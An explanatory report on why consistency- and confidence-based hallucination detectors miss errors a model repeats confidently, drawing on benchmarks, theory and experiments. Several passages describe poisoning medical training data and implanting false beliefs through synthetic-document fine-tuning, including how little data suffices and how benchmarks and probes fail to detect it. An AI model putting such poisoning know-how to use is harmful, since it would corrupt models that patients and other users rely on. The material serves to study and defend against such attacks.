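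Even if the objection were right, a consistency-based detector would still miss the problem. A model that picks one reading of an underspecified question and answers "walk" every time gives the user no warning. The model could avoid this by asking where the car is, but Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, points out that users would soon tire of a chatbot that always asked what they meant.

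### Newer models and wider tests

Danilevsky also says that the viral question no longer works because "it's been learned", but some consumer chatbots still failed a reworded version in May 2026. For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks asked them about a dirty car and a car wash 100 feet away. Horrocks tested each configuration once, and 21 of the 51 runs failed. Claude Opus 4.7 passed, and so did most of the GPT models with extended reasoning switched on. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes.

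With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error. Horrocks takes this as a sign of one shared response path rather than four separate mistakes.

Later success on the famous question is weak evidence of better physical common sense because the answer has circulated widely online, so tests with less familiar questions are more informative. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests 20 kinds of common-sense mistake with 100 questions, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock where your boat needs repairs. Accuracy across eight models ranged from 39.7% for GPT-4o to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. Questions with a hidden physical constraint were among the hardest, with an average accuracy of 40%, and three of the 100 questions never received a correct answer from any model.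 Extended thinking raised overall accuracy by only about three percentage points.

Tang's results also allow a rough count of the questions a model got wrong every time. The paper describes ten runs per question, but it also gives a total of 300 responses per model for the 100 questions, and its percentages fit three runs, not ten. If there were three runs, GPT-5.4 gave 212 right answers out of 300, and 189 of those came from the 63 questions it got right all three times. The other 23 came from questions it got right once or twice, so there were between 12 and 23 such questions. That leaves between 14 and 25 questions that it got wrong every time.

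Asking again in different words may not expose the error either. In Mindgard's *Some AI scribes think it’s impossible to hold a wooden ruler*, a tester described holding a 30 cm ruler by both ends and asked GPT-5.2 Instant what happens if one hand lets go. The model answered that the ruler would swing down and hang vertically, although a firm grip easily keeps it level. When the tester asked whether the ruler could stay horizontal, the model repeated its conclusion and the same argument about torque. This is a single conversation chosen by a security company, so it shows only that the error can persist after a follow-up question.

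By July 2026, when Li and colleagues ran CORE-100, the strongest models had largely stopped making the car-wash kind of mistake. On the 16 scenarios in which an object has to be at the destination, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did so 96% of the time. But GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. GPT-5.4 usually chose wrongly on eight of the 16 scenarios and correctly on the other eight, rather than wavering on all of them.

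Models have since passed the human average on a broader test, SimpleBench. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of which contain a trick. Nine non-specialists averaged 83.7%. In November 2025, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76.4%. By September 2026, according to the website Tabbit, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%.

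Leading models that reason before they answer therefore mostly answer the original car-wash question correctly, and the wider class of error is becoming rarer. SimpleBench's scores are averages over five runs, so they don't show how many of the remaining errors a consistency-based detector would catch. A model that scores 86.6% could be wrong every time on about 13% of the questions or wrong occasionally on many more.

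## What happens when the training data contain the falsehood?

A model can recommend walking to a car wash even if nothing in its training text gave that advice. Other errors come from false claims that appear many times in the training text. Farquhar and colleagues left such errors out of their study of semantic entropy. An uncertainty-based detector should struggle with them because of how models learn.

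### How repetition becomes confidence

During training, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. The loss for one prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. This formula does not depend on whether the text is true.

Suppose that 90% of the passages answering some question state a myth and 10% state the truth. If the model gives the myth a probability of $p$ and the truth the rest, its average loss on those answers is

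$$L(p) = -0.9 \ln p - 0.1 \ln (1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at $p = 0.9$, where it is 0.33 nats. A model that gave the truth a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 2.08 nats. Training therefore moves the probability the model gives the myth towards the rate at which the text repeats it.

A model that reproduces this rate gives the myth in nine samples out of ten on average, and the entropy of its answers is 0.33 nats. The entropy would be the same if 90% of the passages stated the truth. A detector with ten samples and a threshold of 0.4 nats passes any question where at least nine answers match. It would pass this question with the myth as the majority answer about 74% of the time.

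| Share of passages stating the myth | Entropy (nats) | Chance that ten samples all give the myth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.61 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.06 | 90% |

The warning gets weaker as the myth becomes more common, and lowering the temperature weakens it further. For a one-token answer, a temperature of 0.5 raises the myth's probability from 0.90 to 0.99, and ten samples then all agree on it 88% of the time.

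### How closely do models follow their data?

The calculation assumes that a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this assumption by training models from scratch on mathematical problems with contradictory solutions, half correct and half wrong. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version and all followed a single false rule in another.

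The main measure is the correct solution's share of the probability:

$$R = \frac{c}{c + \sum_i w_i}$$

Here $c$ is the model's probability for the correct solution, and the $w_i$ are its probabilities for all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters scored between 54.5% and 56.8% against random errors, a modest preference for the truth. Against the single false rule, they scored between 49.3% and 50.7%, which indicates no preference for the truth when the falsehood is consistent.

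When the false rule outnumbered the truth by four to one, the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 90% of pairs. The one exception to the general pattern was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution. With that rule, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution the higher probability in 55.6% of pairs. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, and the models are much too small to show what happens in commercial ones.

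The consistency of the falsehoods also affects whether a detector can find them. Suppose the training data contain 20 copies of a question, 16 of them with a wrong answer. If all 16 give the same wrong answer, a model that matches these frequencies has an entropy of 0.50 nats. If four give the same wrong answer and the other twelve each give a different one, the entropy is 2.44 nats. Entropy would flag only the second case, though both contain the same number of wrong answers.

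In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model on questions about fictional entities, so it couldn't draw on earlier knowledge. They varied the share of wrong answers in the training data from 0% to 100%, and the share of those wrong answers that were identical from 25% to 100%. They counted a wrong answer from the model as a "delusion" if the model's confidence in it exceeded its average confidence in correct answers.

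Delusions became more common as the share of wrong answers rose, and they increased faster when the wrong answers were more alike. When the wrong answers varied more, the model still made mistakes but was less likely to be confident in any one of them. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the repeated-myth calculation directly, and its results support it.

However, the definition of a delusion may exaggerate the effect. Noisier data probably reduce a model's confidence in its correct answers too, which lowers the confidence a wrong answer needs to count as a delusion. Some delusions also occurred when all the training answers were correct, so false data can't be the only cause.

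A model might also learn which kinds of text are reliable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles whose events annotators had labelled as true or false. Two events in the same article were both false about twice as often as expected if false events were spread at random (0.09% compared with 0.044%). A model that has just processed one false statement can therefore lower its loss by predicting that more will follow. If it learns to do so, it might give a myth found mainly on unreliable pages a much lower probability when the question reads like an encyclopedia entry.

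The news data are weak evidence for this, because labels of this kind record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An event labeled "false" can be one that the article correctly says did not happen.

### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of falsehoods learned from human writing. It defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely under the distribution of the model's training text. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-3 said that coughing can help stop a heart attack and linked knuckle cracking to arthritis.

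The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, chosen because some people would answer them wrongly. The best of the original models, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human with internet access. Replies such as "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative.

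Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model scored 17% lower than a model one-sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a smaller GPT-3 model answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues consider two explanations. Larger models may be better at learning the misconceptions in their training text, or the questions may exploit some other weakness. The second is plausible because the researchers tested many questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it answered correctly every time, leaving 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. But two findings favour the first explanation. Larger models did better on questions with the same wording pattern that didn't involve a misconception, and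 the trend also appeared in model families that weren't used to select the questions.

The trend with model size is now mainly of historical interest. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, including WebGPT, which could search the web, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. These scored higher than the original models but still well below humans. More training on the same text may strengthen a misconception, but developers can add other kinds of training or give the model access to sources.

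TruthfulQA also has weaknesses as a test of current models. Its questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a newer model may have learned them. An outside reviewer disagreed with 7% of the reference answers in a sample of 100, although Lin and colleagues suspect the reviewer made some mistakes.

Each model gave one answer per question at temperature 0, so the headline results don't show how well an entropy detector would do on these questions. The way the questions were selected doesn't show this either, because the process removed questions that GPT-3 always got right but kept those it got wrong only some of the time, and an entropy detector could flag many of those. Low entropy on widely repeated misconceptions is therefore an inference from how training works, and the 58% figure doesn't measure it.

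### Contaminated medical data

False claims can enter training data by accident, when a developer collects text from the web, or because someone puts them there deliberately. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated deliberate insertion in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. They found that even a small amount of medical misinformation in the training data can produce a model that endangers patients, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency.

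The study used the Pile, a large public collection of training text. TechSpot reports that the researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the information on one of three medical topics with misinformation written by GPT-3.5. The resulting models produced more misinformation on that topic and more harmful content on other medical subjects. When the researchers reduced the proportion of misinformation to 0.001% to find the lowest harmful level, more than 7% of answers still contained incorrect information.

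A model trained on the clean data also makes mistakes, so that last figure means little without its error rate. But NYU Langone, the medical centre where members of the team work, also reports a significantly greater risk of harm when falsehoods make up 0.001% of the training data.

Simple frequency matching doesn't easily explain an effect at such a low level. About 4.5% of the Pile's documents mention the study's three topics. If 0.001% of the collection is misinformation about them, that misinformation makes up about one part in 4,500 of the text on those topics. A model that reproduced this rate would almost never repeat it.

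The false text may have concerned narrow claims that little else in the Pile covered, so it made up a large share of the relevant passages despite being a tiny share of the whole. Or the models may have learned something more general, such as a careless way of writing about medicine. The harm spread to other subjects, which points to the second explanation, though both could be true.

If nothing in the training text contradicts a false claim, a model may repeat it in every sample, and semantic entropy would then miss it. If plenty of accurate text contradicts the claim, the samples should often disagree, and semantic entropy could flag the question. The reported figures count harmful answers but don't measure how consistently a model gives them, so they don't show which case is more common.

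NYU Langone reports that standard medical benchmarks did not identify the contaminated models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o, whose benchmark scores stayed close to those of clean versions after researchers fine-tuned it on false medical data. A benchmark covers many subjects, so a model can do well overall while being wrong about a few claims. The theorem by Tomov and colleagues has the same gap.

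Checking each answer against a biomedical knowledge graph avoids this problem because the graph's information comes from outside the model. The graph is a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts.

### Facts implanted by fine-tuning

Researchers can study learned falsehoods more closely by choosing the falsehood themselves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, in varied forms such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

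The claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, contradicted recent news or technical knowledge. The most extreme, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science.

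Slocum and colleagues first tested whether models used the implanted claims in related tasks. For example, a model trained on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The fine-tuned models generally used the claims, though less reliably when the claims were absurd.

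The models mostly kept to the claims when a prompt warned that they had learned something false and told them to reason from first principles, and when Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions over four turns of debate. By contrast, models that had received the same falsehood only in a prompt often abandoned it under pressure.

Letting Qwen3 32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens also made almost no difference, and the model switched between the true and false claims in at most 10% of its reasoning texts. Across several families of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models were at least as likely as smaller ones to keep the implanted claims.

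The absurd claims were less stable. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Comparing answers to different kinds of question might reveal this conflict, though repeating a physics problem would not. *Illusions of Confidence?* proposed such a check, based on related facts. It would be less useful for the plausible claims, because the models' answers to related questions were generally consistent with the falsehood too.

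The documents' apparent reliability mattered less than the news-article evidence suggests it could. It made no clear difference whether the claims were attributed to well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. In another test, each document began with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The model could recognise these warnings when asked, but they weakened its belief only in the absurd claims. Articles debunking a myth may therefore also help to teach it, though the experiment didn't test ordinary debunking.

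These results depend on heavy repetition. An implanted claim typically began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents that supported it, or 1 to 5 million tokens. The claim's prior plausibility, measured by the probability the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions, explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

Slocum and colleagues measured how often answers agreed with the implanted claim, not how much answers to the same question varied. A model that keeps asserting a falsehood through debate and reasoning would presumably give answers with low semantic entropy when asked about it directly, but that is an inference from the belief measurements.

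An ordinary probe, trained on true and false statements about general knowledge, usually classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. The exceptions tended to be absurd claims. This is a problem for anyone relying on such a probe, because it learns how the model represents true statements, and the model had come to represent most of the implanted claims in a similar way.

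A second kind of probe did better. The researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims together in Llama 3.1 8B and trained the probe on labelled examples that included other implanted claims. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the original training data and three of the five about earlier events. A developer looking for unknown contamination wouldn't have such labelled examples.

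The better probe may also have detected surprise rather than falsehood. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and a fine-tuned model often named the implanted claim when asked whether it had any surprising beliefs. This cue would be unreliable for detecting common misconceptions, since ordinary writing presents them as unremarkable.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original version can reveal the change without using uncertainty. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found signs of the implanted subject in the difference between the two models' activations. Slocum and colleagues found such signs even when the models were processing unrelated web text. The signs were weaker with fewer synthetic documents or more ordinary text in the training mix.

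This method requires a copy of the model from before it learned the falsehood. A company that fine-tunes an existing model may have one, but if the model learned the falsehood during its original training, there is no earlier version to compare it with.

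## Can accurate training data also produce confident falsehoods?

Removing every false claim from the training data would not prevent confident errors, because a model can learn a true pattern and apply it to someone who doesn't fit. Suppose most people in the training text with the surname Volkov were born in Russia. If a user asks where an unfamiliar Volkov was born, a model may answer "Russia" every time, even if this one was born in Chicago.

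This is an example of a spurious correlation, a statistical link between two things where neither causes the other. A surname can help predict a birthplace but doesn't cause it.

### Invented people with predictable surnames

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, built a dataset in which they could control the strength of such a correlation. They generated profiles of 20,000 people, each with six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. The training text described half of these people, each in 50 differently worded passages. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on this text, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about 5,000 of those people.

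A number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the correlation. With probability $\rho$, a person gets the attribute assigned to their surname. Otherwise, the program picks one at random from all possible values. The profiles contain no errors, because the people exist only in the data.

Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities and $\rho$ is 0.9. A stranger's birthplace is then the city assigned to their surname with probability

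$$0.9 + \frac{0.1}{100} = 0.901$$

A well-calibrated model should give that city a probability of 0.901 and each of the others 0.001. If it always names the likeliest city, it will be wrong about 9.9% of strangers. The same calculation for other values of $\rho$ gives:

| $\rho$ | Strangers for whom the likeliest city is wrong | Entropy (nats) | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
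| 0 | 99% | 4.61 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 49.5% | 2.97 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9.9% | 0.78 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.10 | 91% |

A stronger correlation makes errors rarer but harder to detect. The model's probabilities are the same for every stranger with a given surname, so its answers about a Volkov from Chicago and a Volkov from Moscow have the same entropy. A score based on those probabilities can't separate the wrong answer from the right one. At most, a detector can flag both people as strangers.

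### Known people and strangers

Wang and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify hallucinated birthplaces. They changed the middle names of 2,000 people from the training text to create people who weren't in it, then asked the model for the birthplaces of both groups. They counted the answers about the new people as hallucinations. The detectors were perplexity (a measure of how improbable the answer's tokens are), the entropy of the token probabilities, that entropy within a sliding window, a score based on the model's attention patterns, and a probe.

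Some detectors worked well when $\rho$ was 0, but their AUROC fell sharply as $\rho$ rose, and most performed poorly at 0.9. The same happened with SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model that the researchers trained further on the invented profiles mixed with ordinary web text.

The test measures whether a detector can separate familiar people from unfamiliar ones, which isn't the same as separating right answers from wrong ones. A person created by changing a middle name has no true birthplace. If such people followed the same pattern as everyone else, the model's guess would be right about 90% of the time at $\rho = 0.9$, and high confidence would be justified. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* that a confident claim about an unseen case can be a valid inference or a hallucination, but this test counts both as hallucinations.

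The correlation alone doesn't explain why the detectors did so badly. A model that had memorised every known person's birth city would give each of those cities a probability near 1, compared with 0.901 for a stranger's most likely city. Ranking people by those exact probabilities would separate the two groups perfectly. A detector that only compared ten samples would do worse, because all ten answers would match for 35% of strangers, as they would for known people. Its AUROC would be $0.65 + 0.35/2$, or about 0.82.

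If the probability-based detectors did worse than this, the model had probably not memorised individuals so cleanly. A likely reason is that the correlation weakens the training signal for the individual memories that would make strangers stand out. When $\rho$ is 0, memorising someone's birth city lowers the model's loss on it by 4.61 nats. When $\rho$ is 0.9, a model that has learned the surname pattern lowers its loss by only 0.78 nats on average by also memorising the person.

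A correlation in the wording of questions can impair hallucination detection in a similar way. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues linked certain question templates to a person's profession. Perplexity detected hallucinations with an AUROC of almost 1 without this link, but its AUROC fell sharply as the link got stronger.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train a model to decline questions about unfamiliar people. Wang and colleagues added such questions to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. They then tested the models on 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown ones with a similar mix of names.

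As $\rho$ rose, the models correctly answered fewer questions about known people and declined fewer questions about unknown people. This happened at every size tested, from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and larger models were no more robust.

A medium-sized model rarely gave wrong answers about known people. Nearly all its lost accuracy came from answering "I don't know" to questions it could have answered about people in its training text. The model had become worse at distinguishing known people from strangers, so it also answered questions it should have declined. Making it more cautious would reduce those answers but lead it to decline more questions it could have answered.

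### Associations in real models

Nobody can set $\rho$ for the text that trained a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate how strongly questions and answers were associated. They put the short factual questions of a benchmark called SimpleQA to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Each model answered every question ten times, and its most common answer counted as its final one. A language model then picked out the entities, such as people, organisations and dates, in the question and the answer. The strength of the association was their Jaccard similarity:

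$$J = \frac{\text{number of articles that mention both}}{\text{number of articles that mention either}}$$

If the question's entity appears in 1,000 articles, the answer's in 500 and both together in 100, $J$ is $100/1{,}400$, or about 0.07.

The researchers divided the questions into five groups by this score. In groups with a higher $J$, the models stated higher confidence and the ten answers agreed more. For the two smaller open models, the researchers also tested the five detectors from the synthetic study. All five got worse as $J$ rose, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group.

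One question asked which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve was elected to in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

| Answer | $J$ with "computer scientist" | $J$ with "Sarita Vikram Adve" |
|---|---|---|
| Association for Computing Machinery (wrong) | 0.0785 | 0.0006 |
| American Academy of Arts and Sciences (right) | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

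Wang and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the link between computer scientists and the ACM, although it had very probably seen the correct fact in training. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism, in which a model has the relevant knowledge but a competing association between an entity and a keyword overrides it. The table fits this explanation, but Adve's own name is also more strongly associated with the ACM than with the Academy, so her profession may not be the only source of the error.

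A high $J$ doesn't show that an association is spurious. Paris and France appear together in many articles because Paris is the capital of France. Tomov and colleagues instead used Wikipedia co-occurrence to estimate how often each correct answer should appear. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that models hallucinated less, on average, when the wording of a prompt was more common in the training data.

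Confidence could therefore rise with $J$ just because more answers are correct. Suppose a model rates its confidence at 5 when it is right and 3 when it is wrong. If 20% of its answers are right in one group and 60% in another, its average confidence is 3.4 in the first and 4.2 in the second, even though its confidence in wrong answers is the same in both. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger associations make models more confident in their wrong answers, but the averages they describe seem to include right answers too.

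The fall in AUROC is better evidence, because AUROC doesn't depend on how many of a group's answers are right. But it doesn't prove that the associations cause the problem, since questions with a high $J$ may also differ in subject or in how subtle the wrong answers are. A more direct test would compare the $J$ of the model's answer with the $J$ of the correct answer for every question, as the table does for Adve.

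### A proof for a simpler learner

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that confidence can't reveal such errors in a model that generalises. The argument uses kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from the labels of similar training points. A function called the kernel measures the similarity.

In their set-up, the data points lie on a sphere and are labelled +1 or −1. One part of the sphere, the correlation region, has an area where 99% of the labels are +1 and another where 99% are −1. These areas represent surnames that predict a birthplace. The rest of the sphere is the noisy region, where each label is a coin flip, so a model can reliably get one right only by memorising it.

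The learner chooses a function $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is a training point, $y_i$ is its label and the last term penalises complicated functions. The size of the prediction, $|f(x)|$, serves as the confidence, and a detector flags any point where it is below a threshold $\tau$. With a large training set, the typical confidence depends on the kind of learner:

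| Learner | Correlation region, seen | Correlation region, unseen | Noisy region, seen | Noisy region, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooths over individual labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Only memorises | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Memorises and generalises | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |

The average label is 0.98 when 99% of labels are +1 and 1% are -1, since $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$. A learner that only memorises makes detection trivial, because its confidence is zero on everything it hasn't seen. But it also cannot predict new cases, even those the correlation would predict correctly. This happens when the kernel is so narrow that no other point counts as similar.

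The learner in the last row most resembles a language model, which has to retain individual facts and also handle new questions. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector correctly flags unseen points in the noisy region but passes those in the correlation region. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed threshold below 0.98.

That condition still allows a threshold of 0.99 to separate seen points from unseen ones in the table, although noise could easily hide such a narrow margin in practice. The learner's confidence is justified, because its prediction in the correlation region has the right sign 99% of the time. The theorem therefore shows that high confidence isn't evidence that a learner has seen a case before, not that confident predictions about unseen cases are usually wrong.

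The argument extends to neural networks only under special conditions. Extremely wide networks can behave like kernel regression with a kernel that stays fixed during training, but real language models have finite width, produce sequences of tokens and train on a different loss. Wang and colleagues found the same decline in detection in a small ordinary network, which supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size in GPT-5.

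### Facts that follow no pattern

Models also make errors where there is no misleading correlation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training on error-free text still produces them. They show that any language model can double as a classifier of valid and invalid statements, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the classifier makes mistakes, the model must also generate errors:

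$$err \ge 2\,err_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $err$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $err_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and invalid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If invalid statements vastly outnumber valid ones and the model is well calibrated, a 10% classification error rate means at least about 20% of the model's output is wrong.

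For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound depends on how many appear only once in the training data. The bound builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts correction terms, so with 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the bound is 18% minus $\delta$.

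These results apply to base models, before any further training. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text.

The bounds limit how often a model can be right, but they don't limit how much its wrong answers vary. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, reports that a chatbot also gave three different titles for his dissertation, all wrong. A consistency-based detector should catch errors like these, because no pattern in the data favours one wrong answer.

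Errors also occur when a model represents a task poorly, and these errors can vary much less. Asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" each time. If nine of the ten answers had matched, a detector with an entropy threshold of 0.4 nats would not have flagged them.

An older type of model shows that the same error rate can come with any amount of variation. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it. Kalai and colleagues consider the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", which should end in "her mind" and "his mind". The model sees only "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability $q$ in both cases. Its error rate is

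$$\frac{1-q}{2} + \frac{q}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $q$. If $q$ is 0.5, the answers vary as much as two answers can. If $q$ is 1, the model always answers "her mind" and the entropy is zero.

Later training may make a model's guesses more consistent. Kalai and colleagues note that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", which rewards guessing. This scoring also rewards repeating the best guess. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being correct. A model that samples them in those proportions scores $0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$ on average, whereas one that always gives the most likely answer scores 0.5. Training on this score could therefore make a model repeat one guess instead of varying its guesses, although Kalai and colleagues don't test for this.

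### Facts that don't fit in memory

A model can make confident errors even when the facts appear in its training data, if it has too little room to store them. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) treats this lack of room and facts missing from the data as separate sources of error. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) asked how a model with limited memory should judge whether a claim is one of the facts it has learned. They assumed perfect data, facts with no pattern, and far more plausible false claims than true ones.

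The best strategy is provably to give every fact the same high confidence, give a small fraction $q$ of false claims that same confidence, and give the rest zero. This takes $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of memory per fact, so with 10 bits per fact, one false claim in 1,024 gets the same confidence as the facts. No threshold on this confidence can reject those claims without also rejecting the facts.

With birthdays, this would sometimes produce a consistent error. A stranger has 365 possible birthdays, and if each has an independent 1-in-1,024 chance of looking like a fact to the model, exactly one will do so for about 25% of strangers. A model that answered with the date that looked most like a fact would give that same date every time it was asked about that stranger. This example goes beyond the theorem, which is about judging claims rather than generating answers.

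Guo and Li tested the prediction by training tiny models, with about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters, to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The models gave some false strings the same high scores as the true ones. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers. Its scores for true and false numbers differed by only 14% to 22% more than the theoretical minimum for the same error rates.

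Learning general rules leaves a model less memory for facts. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, if rules take up 3 of the 10 bits available per fact, the lowest possible rate of accepting false claims rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 128. They also trained models on invented family-style relationships, with rules such as "a father's mother is a grandmother." With the amount of training data fixed, models of the same size accepted more false claims when they had more rules to learn, and larger models accepted fewer.

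That seems to conflict with the finding by Wang and colleagues that larger models were no better at refusing questions about people absent from the training data. But their models probably had plenty of capacity. The 10,000 people in the data had 60,000 attributes, which would take 1.2 million bits to store at a generous 20 bits each. Guo and Li's tiny models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and even at a tenth of that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could store 20 million bits. Extra capacity helps when a model has run out of room for facts in its training data, but it adds no information about a Volkov who never appeared there.

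## Which checks catch errors that uncertainty misses?

When a model repeats an error confidently, its answers and probabilities look much as they do when it is right. A useful check therefore needs another source of information, such as a second model, outside documents or the first model's activations. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) tried to predict which checks catch which errors by sorting wrong answers into four types, based on whether the answer changes between samples and whether its tokens have a high probability.

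| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: consistency, judge models | Entrenched: judge models only |
| Low token probability | Confabulation: all three checks | Knotted: token probability, judge models |

A judge model is a language model that assesses whether another model's answer is correct. According to Chauhan, it can catch that model's entrenched errors only if the two were trained independently.

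Drift and Knotted are both possible because a model can divide its probability among many phrasings of one answer, and a long sentence can have a high average probability even if the one word that matters is a guess. Without this explanation, the two may seem contradictory, since we expect likely answers to recur more often than unlikely ones. This report uses "confabulation" more narrowly than Farquhar and colleagues, whose definition would include Drift.

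### The test on three models

Chauhan asked Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 500 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA and PopQA contain factual questions, HaluEval is designed to test for hallucination, and SelfAware's questions are unanswerable. Six detectors measured consistency across samples, and five used token probabilities, including P(True). The other four were judges: the answering model, the other two models and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the best AUROC in each group, in the order consistency / token probability / judges.

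| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 / 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.67 / 0.63 |
| HaluEval | 0.66 / 0.64 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| PopQA | 0.67 / 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.69 / 0.73 |
| SelfAware | 0.59 / 0.50 / 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.51 / 0.53 |

On TriviaQA, the best scores fell from 0.79–0.84 for Llama to 0.65–0.68 for GPT-4o. Chauhan's explanation is that more of the stronger model's errors are entrenched. But if that fully explained the drop, and judges could catch entrenched errors, the judges should have outperformed the other methods for GPT-4o, and they didn't. On PopQA, consistency and token probability worked better for GPT-4o than for Llama.

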